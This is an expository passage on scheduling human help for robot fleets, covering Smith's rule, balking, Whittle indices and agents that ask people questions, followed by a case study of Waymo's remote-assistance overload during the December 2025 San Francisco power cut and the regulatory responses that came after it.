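The cheaper order follows *Smith's rule*, which dates from 1956: help the robot with the highest waiting cost divided by service time first. To see why it works, take two neighbours in the queue, i and j, with waiting costs c and service times S. If i goes first, j waits S_i steps longer, which costs c_j·S_i. If j goes first, the extra cost is c_i·S_j. Helping i first is therefore cheaper when

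c_i / S_i > c_j / S_j.

If an order breaks the rule, swapping some pair of neighbouring robots will lower the total. The rule becomes *shortest job first* when all robots are equally urgent, and most urgent first when all interventions take equally long.

A robot's uncertainty measures neither urgency nor service time. If the novelty scores of A, B and C are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5, helping the most uncertain robot first gives the order B, A, C and a cost of 145. Unfamiliar problems may also take longer to solve, and Smith's rule would then move them towards the back of the queue.

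Smith's rule is guaranteed to be best only if all the requests have already arrived. Suppose A asks while the supervisor is free, and B and C ask one step later. If the supervisor starts on A at once and then follows Smith's rule, the total cost is 155, hardly better than the 165 for first-in-first-out. Waiting one step before starting would have cut the cost to 26, but the supervisor would have had to know that B and C were about to ask.

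Like Fleet-DAgger's ranking, Smith's rule can leave one robot waiting forever. Suppose there are two robots like C, and each works alone for fewer than ten steps between requests. Whenever the supervisor finishes with one, the other is already waiting, so A never gets help. One remedy is to let a robot's waiting cost grow with time. If A's cost rises by 1 for every 50 steps it waits, A moves to the front after 550 steps.

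### One request at a time, or the whole queue

Ranking the requests saves time only if supervisors work as well on a robot a program picks as on one they choose themselves. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tested this in two experiments. Participants used simulated wheeled robots to search an office building for victims. The robots followed set routes until something failed. The participant then had to steer the failed robot to its next waypoint while watching the camera pictures and marking victims on a map.

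*Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2011) reported the first experiment, in which thirty participants each supervised six robots in three 15-minute sessions. One display had no alarms, another listed every failed robot, and a third showed only the oldest alarm and hid the rest until the participant had dealt with it. All the failures were equally hard to repair, so the order of repair should have made no difference.

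Participants found as many victims with one display as with another. But the fuller account by Lewis, Chien and colleagues, *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, reports that failed robots waited for a total of 933 seconds per session with the full list, 1,120 with one alarm at a time and 1,210 with no alarms. If these totals cover all six robots, they amount to 17, 21 and 22 per cent of the robots' combined time. Only the difference between the full list and no alarms was statistically significant. Participants with the full list also turned to robots that had a victim in view significantly sooner than participants with either other display.

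In the second experiment, some failures were harder to repair than others, so a program that chose the order of repairs might help. Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012), in *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, compared the full list of alarms with two displays that showed one alarm at a time, either the oldest or the one with the shortest expected repair. Thirty people each supervised eight robots. A robot could be stuck, send a frozen camera picture, respond to steering two or three seconds late, or vanish from the map. In a pretest with ten people, the map failure took longest to repair.

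| Display | Victims missed | Victims marked wrongly | Seconds from selecting a robot to marking its victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 15 | 1.1 | 389 |
| Shortest repair only | 13 | 1.2 | 478 |
| Oldest alarm only | 11 | 2.0 | 583 |

The times in the last column are presumably totals for a session. Participants again found about the same number of victims with every display. They repaired more failures with the full list or the shortest-repair display than with the oldest-alarm display, but they found the full list the most frustrating.

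In 2012, Chien and colleagues concluded from these results that a program can schedule an operator's attention effectively, since the shortest-repair display was never the worst on any measure. Two years later, Lewis, Chien and colleagues emphasised in *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots* that this display should have beaten the full list and didn't. Both readings are fair, because being told which robot to help did participants little harm but doing the quickest repairs first did not show its theoretical advantage. Some participants with the full list may have been choosing short repairs anyway.

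Lewis and colleagues suggest that people switch between robots less efficiently when they can't choose which one to help. The distance between robots doesn't explain the result. People may have to get their bearings again when the next robot is far away, but the average distance between successive robots was about the same whether the participant or the program chose. A display that listed every request and marked the recommended one would leave people the choice, but neither experiment included one.

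Participants in Hoque and colleagues' three-robot study also could not choose which robot to help. This probably mattered little, because more than one robot was rarely waiting. In a larger fleet, having no choice could slow people down and cancel some of the time that helping robots in a good order saves in theory.

### Robots that may decline to queue

All these rules take the queue as given. In some situations, a robot could do better by staying out of it and dealing with the difficulty alone. Queueing theorists call this *balking*, and Naor gave the classic rule for it in 1969. A customer who finds n others in the system should join if

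R − n·C·S ≥ 0,

where R is the value of being served, C the cost of waiting per unit of time and S the average service time. If help is worth 100 steps of waiting and takes 23 steps on average, a robot should join when there are at most four others ahead of it.

For robots, the rule doesn't account for what happens to a robot that doesn't join the queue. Suppose an intervention takes 4 minutes, and a robot that carries on alone and fails loses 20 minutes. A robot with a 20 per cent chance of failing can expect to lose 4 minutes by carrying on, so it shouldn't join the queue if it would have to wait at all. At a 40 per cent chance, the expected loss is 8 minutes, so it should join if the wait is under 4 minutes. At 90 per cent, the expected loss is 18 minutes, so it should accept a wait of up to 14 minutes.

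Raeissi and Farinelli had robots learn from experience whether to join the queue. In their simulation, five boats monitor water quality at 30 locations, and one operator handles their requests for help in the order they arrive. A boat that carries on without help fails with a probability of 0.9 if its battery is low, 0.4 if it has reached a dangerous area and 0.2 if it is about to lose its connection. A failure takes the operator longer to fix than the original problem.

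They describe the problem as a *decentralised Markov decision process*. Each boat sees only its own part of the state and chooses its own actions, but all the boats share the goal of reducing the team's idle time. A boat's state consists of its condition, the number of locations it still has to visit and, in the best version, the number of boats in the queue. It can either join the queue or balk.

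Solving such a problem exactly is generally out of reach, so each boat learns separately by *Q-learning*. It keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After every decision, it moves the value a tenth of the way towards the reward r it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.1 · (r + 0.9 · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)).

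A boat earns less for joining a longer queue, and it earns 0.3 for getting through alone. Failing alone carries a penalty, but the formula adds one point for every boat in the queue, apparently to keep boats out of long queues. With the simulation's values, a boat that fails alone earns the number of waiting boats minus 2.16. Taken literally, the formula gives a boat 0.84 for failing while three others wait, which is more than the 0.3 for getting through safely.

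The measured idle times don't depend on this formula. Over 30 test runs, boats that could see the queue's length had up to 68 per cent less idle time than boats that always joined a first-in-first-out queue. They also did better than boats that always joined a shortest-job-first queue. Boats that learned without seeing the queue waited longer because they couldn't detect when the operator was busy.

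Requests in this test arrived at a rate of 0.25 per unit of time and the operator could handle 0.27, so if every boat joined the queue, requests would take up 93 per cent of the operator's capacity. With so little spare capacity, removing a few requests shortens the queue a great deal. Balking would help less if the operator had more free time. The only penalty for failure in the simulation was also lost time. A real boat that runs aground might be a total loss, so even a 20 per cent chance of failure could justify a long wait for help.

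### The charge at which help stops being worthwhile

A supervisor with time to spare could also help a robot that is still working, either to speed it up or to keep it out of trouble, whereas balking assumes that a robot needs help only once it is in difficulty. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) includes this kind of help in a model of delivery robots that each travel through a series of waypoints. At every step, a robot may reach the next waypoint, stay where it is or develop a fault, which leaves it stuck until an operator helps. The chances of each outcome differ between robots and places, and change when an operator takes over.

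A robot with seven waypoints can be in 15 states, two at each waypoint and one at the end. Ten such robots have 15¹⁰, or about 577 billion, possible combinations of states, so computing the best allocation for each is impractical. Dahiya and colleagues therefore treat the fleet as a *restless bandit* problem. The name comes from a gambler who has to divide a limited number of plays among slot machines, or one-armed bandits. The robots are "restless" because their states change even when nobody is helping them.

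The usual shortcut is to consider each robot separately and imagine a penalty for every step of operator help. The *Whittle index* of a robot's state is the penalty at which helping the robot and leaving it alone are equally good, so help is worthwhile when the penalty is lower than the index. At each step, the operators help the robots with the highest indices, as long as these are above zero.

A small example using the paper's costs illustrates this. A robot on its last waypoint costs 2 per step while working and 4 while stuck, and an operator's help adds 0.75. Each step's cost counts 0.99 times as much as the previous step's. With an operator, the robot has an 80 per cent chance of finishing at each step, whether or not it is stuck.

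1. Leaving a stuck robot alone for ever costs 4 / (1 − 0.99) = 400.
2. Helping it until it finishes, at a charge of λ per step, costs (4.75 + λ) / (1 − 0.99 × 0.2) = (4.75 + λ) / 0.802.
3. The two are equal when λ is about 316, which is the stuck robot's index.

For a working robot, the comparison must also include the effort of rescuing it if it gets stuck. If it has a 40 per cent chance of staying where it is at each step and a 50 per cent chance of developing a fault, its index is about 21, but the index falls to about 2 if the chance of a fault is 20 per cent. An operator would therefore go to the stuck robot first, and then to the working robot most likely to get stuck. Fleet-DAgger's C.U.R. policy uses a similar order but does not estimate the consequences of a failure.

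The method requires the problem to be *indexable*, meaning that if help is not worthwhile in a state at one charge, it is not worthwhile there at any higher charge. If help stopped being worthwhile at a charge of 5 and became worthwhile again at 8, no single charge could represent the value of helping. Dahiya and colleagues proved that the condition always holds if an operator can drive a stuck robot straight to its next waypoint. If the operator instead has to clear the fault so that the robot can continue from where it was, their proof requires that faults are not too frequent and that repairs are likely enough to succeed.

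The conditions in the proof are stricter than necessary. Of 1,000 random problems with a discount factor of 0.99, 940 were indexable, but only 452 met these conditions.

In simulations with up to four robots and two operators, where it was possible to compute the best allocation, the index policy's cost stayed within 13 per cent of the optimum. It did worse as the number of robots per operator grew. In larger fleets, it had lower costs than three simpler rules. The best of these chose the robots that would benefit most if help were free, and the second best looked only one or two steps ahead. The worst helped stuck robots in random order and ignored all others.

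The index policy is also fast because a computer can calculate each robot's indices in advance. Choosing which of nine robots to help took about two microseconds, whereas looking two steps ahead took about a minute with three operators. But someone has to supply the probabilities of progress, faults and repairs for every waypoint. In the model, operators can also switch robots at every step without losing time, so a real supervisor might do better to stay with a robot whose index has fallen slightly below another's.

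### Schedules made in advance

If the task times are known beforehand, a program can plan the supervisor's whole schedule. In *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams*, Cai, Dahiya and colleagues (2022) assume that each robot has a fixed list of tasks and can complete all of them alone, but that some go faster with the supervisor's help. They aim to have the last robot finish as early as possible.

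Even with perfect information, this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. An exact solver needed about five minutes for three robots with 15 tasks each. Cai and colleagues propose a faster procedure:

1. Find the robot that will finish last, and schedule help for the task where it saves that robot the most time.
2. Repeat until this no longer brings the finishing time forward.
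3. Look for gaps in which the operator is waiting for a robot to reach its scheduled task. Help that robot with an earlier task, so that it arrives sooner and the operator is free for others.
4. Return to step 1, and stop when neither kind of change helps.

In more than 90 per cent of the small simulated cases, the resulting schedule took at most 5 per cent longer than the best possible one. Without help, the robots took on average about 21 per cent longer than the best schedule.

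Unlike a queue, the schedule in step 3 sends the operator to a robot that is not late and has not asked for help, so that the operator is free at a more useful moment. But a robot that is still learning gets into difficulty at unpredictable times, so scheduling help in advance suits predictable work better, such as steering each robot through a doorway it is known to find hard.

### Carrying on after asking

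In most of the systems described so far, a robot either waits for help or carries on without it. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study software agents that can keep working while they wait for help. One person oversees several agents, each missing a piece of information for its task. For example, an agent choosing a supplier may not know the latest acceptable delivery date. The person knows the date, but it may also be in old records.

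In each period, an agent can search the records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing information, or wait. It can also send the person a question. In each period, the person is available with probability a and answers at most one question. While waiting for an answer, the agent can keep working or searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer itself. The penalties are w per period for each unfinished task, c for each search, κ for the interruption caused by each question, and η for the person's time spent on each answer.

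Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. If p is the initial probability that they do, and α the chance that one search finds it there, then after k failures the next search succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, this falls from 30 per cent for the first search to 21 per cent for the second and 2 per cent for the sixth. An agent that has asked and has no other work should continue searching while the person is away as long as

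q(k) · (η + w/a) > c.

The bracket contains the two things a successful search saves, the person's answer and an average wait of 1/a periods. With w = η = 1, a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, searching is worthwhile until five searches have failed.

An agent should sometimes ask for help sooner when it has other work to do. An agent with nothing else to do loses time while it waits, so it may be better off searching first. An agent that has other work, such as comparing prices, can ask at once and do that work while it waits. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a single unit of other work raises the probability that the person has to answer from 50 to 75 per cent, although the agent behaves optimally in both cases. A low number of requests therefore does not always mean that agents use a person's time well.

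### Why no score for a single robot is always right

Smith's rule and the Whittle index both give each robot a score that doesn't depend on the other robots in the queue. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score can always be right if agents may solve their own problems while they wait. Their counterexample has three tasks and a person who is always available. One search finds any answer that is in the records, and searching and asking both carry very small penalties.

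| Task | Cost of delay per period | Chance of finding the answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

With only A and B, the person should answer A first. The first period adds 5.11 to the expected cost whichever task goes first: 5 for delay, 0.10 for asking and answering, and 0.01 for the other agent's search. If A gets the answer, B's search fails with probability 0.9 and B needs another period, which adds 1.10, so the expected total is 5.11 + 0.9 × 1.10 = 6.10. If B gets the answer, A needs a second period with probability 0.25, which adds 4.10, so the expected total is 6.135.

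Adding C reverses the order, even though A and B haven't changed. Answering A first now has a cost of 7.65, because B and C will probably both need the person afterwards. Answering B first has a cost of 7.36, because A will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C.

Wang and colleagues' own method, the *Pairwise Coordination Policy*, allows for such effects. It calculates the lowest expected cost V_i of each task if it had the person to itself, and the lowest cost V_ij of each pair that shares the person. The difference,

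Δ_ij = V_ij − V_i − V_j,

is what the two tasks cost each other by competing for attention. If neither agent can find its answer or do anything else, Δ_ij is the lower of the two delay costs multiplied by the average wait, 1/a. With delay costs of 4 and 1 and a person who is available half the time, it is 1 × 2 = 2. In each period, the program estimates the future cost as the sum of all the V_i and Δ_ij, and chooses the actions with the lowest immediate plus expected future cost.

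In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average 0.07 per cent above the lowest possible, and at worst 1.87 per cent above it. Its cost was 18 to 31 per cent lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking and never searching. Most of that advantage comes from weighing searches against questions. A version that did this for each task separately, without the pairwise terms, had a cost only 1.1 per cent higher than the full policy's. The pairwise terms mattered more as the number of tasks grew, and reduced the cost by 12 per cent with 48 tasks.

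Robots could use several of these ideas. An arm that can't fold one towel but has others to fold should ask for help early and fold the others while it waits. A robot that frees itself should withdraw its request. In Fleet-DAgger, this happens automatically when the robot's priority drops to zero. It may be better for a supervisor to help an urgent robot last if it will probably recover by itself.

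The main difference is that a failed movement can do harm, while a failed search does not. Suppose a robot waiting for help has a 10 per cent chance of recovering with each new attempt, and recovery would save 30 steps of waiting and help. Each attempt saves 3 steps on average. If each attempt also has a 5 per cent chance of knocking over an object that takes 100 steps to replace, it loses 5 steps on average, so the robot should stand still. A robot's problem also often becomes harder while the robot waits, whereas a question in Wang and colleagues' model never becomes harder to answer.

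### When help also teaches

In all these models, helping one robot benefits the others only by leaving the supervisor free sooner. When a fleet shares a learning policy, a correction can also prevent later requests. Suppose such a fleet sends one request every 50 steps, and each takes 23 steps of help. If a 30-step intervention teaches the policy to avoid one in 20 of those requests, it saves 0.023 steps of the supervisor's time per step, so after about 1,300 steps it has saved as much time as it took. Smith's rule would still put a 30-step intervention near the back of the queue.

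If every robot gets help eventually, its place in the queue makes little difference to what the fleet learns. In the example at the start, moving A from last to first would let the fleet learn from its correction 15 steps earlier but raise the waiting cost from 25 to 160. It matters more which robots never get help. A boat that balks and gets through provides no correction, so the next boat in the same situation has the same chance of getting through. Balking reduces idle time now but may keep the fleet dependent on luck, or on the operator, for longer.

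Learning also breaks the Whittle index's assumption that helping one robot leaves the others' chances of progress and failure unchanged. When robots share a policy, each update changes these chances for all of them, so the indices must be recalculated. Even then, the indices would leave out the value of what the policy learns from the help. Akcin and colleagues' ASA estimates that value but not the harm of leaving a robot stuck. To account for both, a fleet would need to predict how much a correction will improve the policy before anyone has given it.

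## The San Francisco power cut of December 2025: when many robots ask at once

A rule for ordering the queue is of little use when most of a fleet is waiting for help. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had hundreds of cars in the area. The cars sent its remote staff far more requests than usual, and some stood at junctions while they waited for an answer.

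The incident happened in Waymo's commercial service, not in a published imitation-learning experiment. The car starts each request, as in robot gating, but the remote assistant gives advice and does not take control. In its accounts of the incident, Waymo doesn't give the threshold that triggers a request or say whether the answers become training data. The incident is therefore evidence about queueing, but not about how well such help trains a policy.

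### What a remote assistant does

Waymo described the process in a letter of February 2026 to Senator Edward Markey:

1. A car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request. It may do so even if it could confidently proceed alone.
2. The system assigns the request to a free assistant who is certified for that kind of question. Assistants do not watch the cars between requests.
3. The assistant answers the question or suggests a path. The work ranges from checking whether a car is clean to finding a way round an obstacle.
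4. The car's software decides whether to follow the advice, and the assistant returns to a shared pool.

According to the letter, cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before anyone answers, but a dark traffic light can be an exception. Waymo's cars are designed to treat one as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car may ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo (2026) explains in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state, that the cars wait for this confirmation.

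An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time an assistant spends reviewing the scene. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) also gives a median one-way transmission time of 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Neither figure shows how long a car waits when every assistant is busy. Markey had asked for the worst-case time as well as the average, but Waymo gave no number for the worst case.

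In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one assistant for every 43 cars. This ratio is only a rough guide to the load, because some of the cars will have been parked or charging, and assistants can answer only the kinds of request they are certified for. Waymo withheld its actual ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential and has not disclosed how many assistants were on duty during the power cut.

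### The evening of 20 December

The first traffic lights failed around noon, and for about five hours Waymo's cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and began parking its cars or calling them back to their depots.

Its filing does not explain why the surge came so late. More lights may have failed by then, and it was getting dark. The backlog may also have led to more requests, since a car standing at a junction makes the traffic around it harder for the next car to interpret.

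Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, an average of about two per car. Some news reports and city accounts mistakenly described these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says not all the stops happened at dark traffic lights, because the count includes cars held up by congestion or other drivers.

More than 96 per cent of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Somebody had to fetch the car in the other cases, of which there were about 60. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings.

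The harm was uneven, which these totals don't show. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (Mass Transit, 2026) reported that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 pm about a car in the way of a fire engine.

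Smith's rule would have put those cars at the front of the queue. But an assistant who sees a dark junction through a car's cameras may not know that a fire engine is three streets away. The people who did know had to telephone for help on the car's behalf, and the surge had slowed that line too. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

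Some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, and a blocked car cannot act on an answer from remote assistance until the car in front of it moves. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent.

Tesla (2026) told the commission that its own cars in San Francisco completed all their rides that day without interruption. Those cars used driver assistance and had a person at the wheel, so there was one supervisor per car and no queue. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how Tesla's software would have performed without a driver.

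### Why average demand misleads

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road, and each sends one request an hour that takes a person one minute to answer. That makes 1,000 minutes of work an hour, which keeps about 17 people busy. If the cars ask independently of each other, more than 25 will need an answer at the same moment only about 2 per cent of the time, so a staff of 25 would usually be enough.

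Once the power fails, each car drives for two minutes and then stops for one while somebody checks the junction. On average, a third of the 1,000 cars would be waiting at any moment, so about 333 people would have to be busy at once.

With 25 people, the company can answer 25 requests a minute. Each answer lets a car drive for two minutes, so on average only 50 cars are moving. Another 25 are getting an answer, and the remaining 925 are waiting, for an average of 37 minutes. Almost the whole fleet would stop within a few minutes of the power cut.

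The queue model for three robots and one person assumed independent requests. As noted there, that assumption fails when requests share a cause, as they did in the power cut. The next table shows the effect of adding staff and reducing questions in the invented example.

| Situation | Staff | Staff needed for no waiting | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 25 | 17 | Almost none | – |
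| Power cut | 25 | 333 | 925 | 37 minutes |
| Power cut, four times the staff | 100 | 333 | 700 | 7 minutes |
| Power cut, a tenth as many questions per minute of driving | 25 | 48 | 475 | 19 minutes |
| Both changes | 100 | 48 | Almost none | – |

Neither change is enough by itself. Calling in 75 extra people without notice is also hard, while a software change can reach every car at once.

Better driving software can make waits during a surge longer if the company cuts staff in response. Suppose the software halves the normal request rate and the company cuts its staff from 25 to 13 to match. If the cars remain unsure about dark signals, the power cut still requires 333 people, and the average wait doubles to 74 minutes. Waymo told Markey that its cars need help less and less often per mile and that staffing levels will change accordingly. That is sensible for ordinary days, but the staff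 needed in an emergency depends on how many cars can be confused at once, which grows with the fleet.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo first changed when its cars ask for help. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Three days after the incident, it announced an update that gives cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". By the end of January, it could mark a whole region as blacked out, which reduces the number of requests from cars there.

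It also set up an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. This is in effect a gate for the whole fleet, because hundreds of similar requests indicate a common cause even when no single one is alarming. On 20 December, nearly an hour passed between the surge and the suspension of the service. An alert could shorten that delay, provided somebody has already decided how to respond to it.

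The changes to staffing are harder to judge. At a hearing before San Francisco's supervisors, the city's legislators, on 2 March 2026, Waymo's representatives said the company had become better at bringing in staff during major incidents, but they could not say how many people it had added. They also described more training for emergency hotline staff and a triage system to decide which problems to handle first. Triage addresses the case of the blocked fire engine because it lets urgent requests go ahead of earlier ones, which a first-in-first-out queue would not do even if it moved faster.

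Two other companies described different safeguards in their replies to Markey. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, reduces the number of robotaxis available, brings in more staff or moves work to another centre. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, requires a truck to remain safe if its request goes unanswered for any reason, by carrying out a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the freeway. Waymo's letter describes a similar fallback for a lost connection. On 20 December, however, the staff had too many requests, and a fallback triggered by a lost connection does not help when the connection works but nobody is free to answer.

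### What officials asked for

The utilities commission asked Waymo how many stops there had been, how long they lasted, what caused them and how they affected emergency services. At a conference on 9 January, Waymo declined to say how many vehicles had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it disclosed the 1,593 stops, but not how long they lasted. Each counted stop lasted at least two minutes, so the total was at least 53 hours and could be far higher.

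At a hearing in March, members of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors again asked Waymo how long its cars had obstructed traffic. They also asked for the ratio of remote staff to cars and when the company would have more capacity. Waymo's representatives declined to answer. The city's emergency and fire departments proposed sending their "avoid the area" warnings directly to Waymo's software, but the company would not commit to that at the hearing.

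Waymo is not the only company that withholds this information. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff help their vehicles. Without the request rate and the time per answer, nobody outside a company can do even the simple calculation in the invented example.

In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the drone study on operators' waiting times, called for federal rules requiring backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. The engineer Philip Koopman argued in the same article that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test because it could damage roads and communications as well as traffic lights.

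California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved new rules for driverless cars on 28 April 2026. Companies must answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). Officials can also declare an area closed to driverless cars, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave it. The rules also set standards for remote staff and require companies to report immobilised vehicles (Sierra Daily News).

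The 30-second limit applies to calls from emergency officials, not to requests from cars. It would have helped the dispatcher who waited 53 minutes, but a company could meet the limit by staffing its telephone line well while its cars still waited a long time for help. Another bill, SB 1246, would set emergency response standards for remote operators and for technicians who go to the scene. It was still awaiting a vote in the State Assembly on 19 August 2026 (Conklin, 2026, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*).

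Dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck again on 4 July 2026, in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that some ran out of power and blocked the road for hours. The reported causes were traffic and flat batteries, not a backlog of questions for remote staff. But the cars again needed help at the same time for the same reason, and this time tow trucks were scarce. A tow takes far longer than a remote answer, so even a few dozen requests can overwhelm the tow crews.

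### Whether a car should still ask when the queue is long

A threshold set for one robot rests on an unstated assumption about how soon someone will answer. Let p be the reduction in the chance of a collision that an answer brings, H the harm a collision would do, h the harm done by each minute the car stands in the road, and w the time until the answer arrives. Asking is worthwhile if

p · H > h · w.

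Suppose, again with invented values, that an answer removes a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision and that blocking a junction for a minute does 1/100,000 as much harm as a collision. The car should then accept a wait of up to 10 minutes. If the answer comes in one minute, the request prevents ten times as much harm as it causes. If the answer takes 38 minutes, as it would in the overloaded fleet, the same request at an equally dangerous junction causes almost four times as much harm as it prevents.

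Raeissi and Farinelli's boats could decline to join a long queue, but a car would also need to consider how its own delay affects others, including an ambulance it can't see, and why the other cars are asking for help. If 300 cars report dark traffic signals within a few minutes, they are almost certainly facing a power cut, and one person can confirm that for all of them. ThriftyDAgger and most of the other gates use only the robot's own state and past, so they would produce 300 separate requests.

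However, a shared answer resolves only the part of the question that all the cars have in common. A supervisor can tell every car that the signals are off, but that doesn't help one car predict whether the van approaching from its left will stop.

The main reason to be wary of letting cars proceed more freely is that a collision may kill someone, whereas a stopped car can usually drive on later, as it did after more than 96 per cent of the long stops. The 7,000 successful crossings don't prove that the waiting cars could have crossed safely too, because the cars may have asked for confirmation at the most difficult junctions. All the cars also run the same software, so if a new rule makes them misjudge one kind of junction, the update could reduce simultaneous requests but cause many cars to make the same mistake at once. Judging whether the update is safe would require collision rates at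 dark signals, because counts of requests before and after it don't measure safety.

A robot that asks for help may still get an unsafe answer. Markey's office cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote assistant gave the car wrong information. Assistants with a long backlog might make such mistakes more often.

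A car can sometimes avoid the choice by pulling over before it asks, or by asking before it reaches the junction. It then does less harm while it waits, which lowers h in the formula. In heavy traffic there may be no room to pull over, which is a reason to take cars off the road while there is still room. If Waymo had suspended its service at noon, when the first lights failed, most of the later stops would probably not have happened. But at noon its cars were still handling the failed lights, and a company that suspended service every time a traffic light failed would strand passengers on many days when nothing else went wrong.
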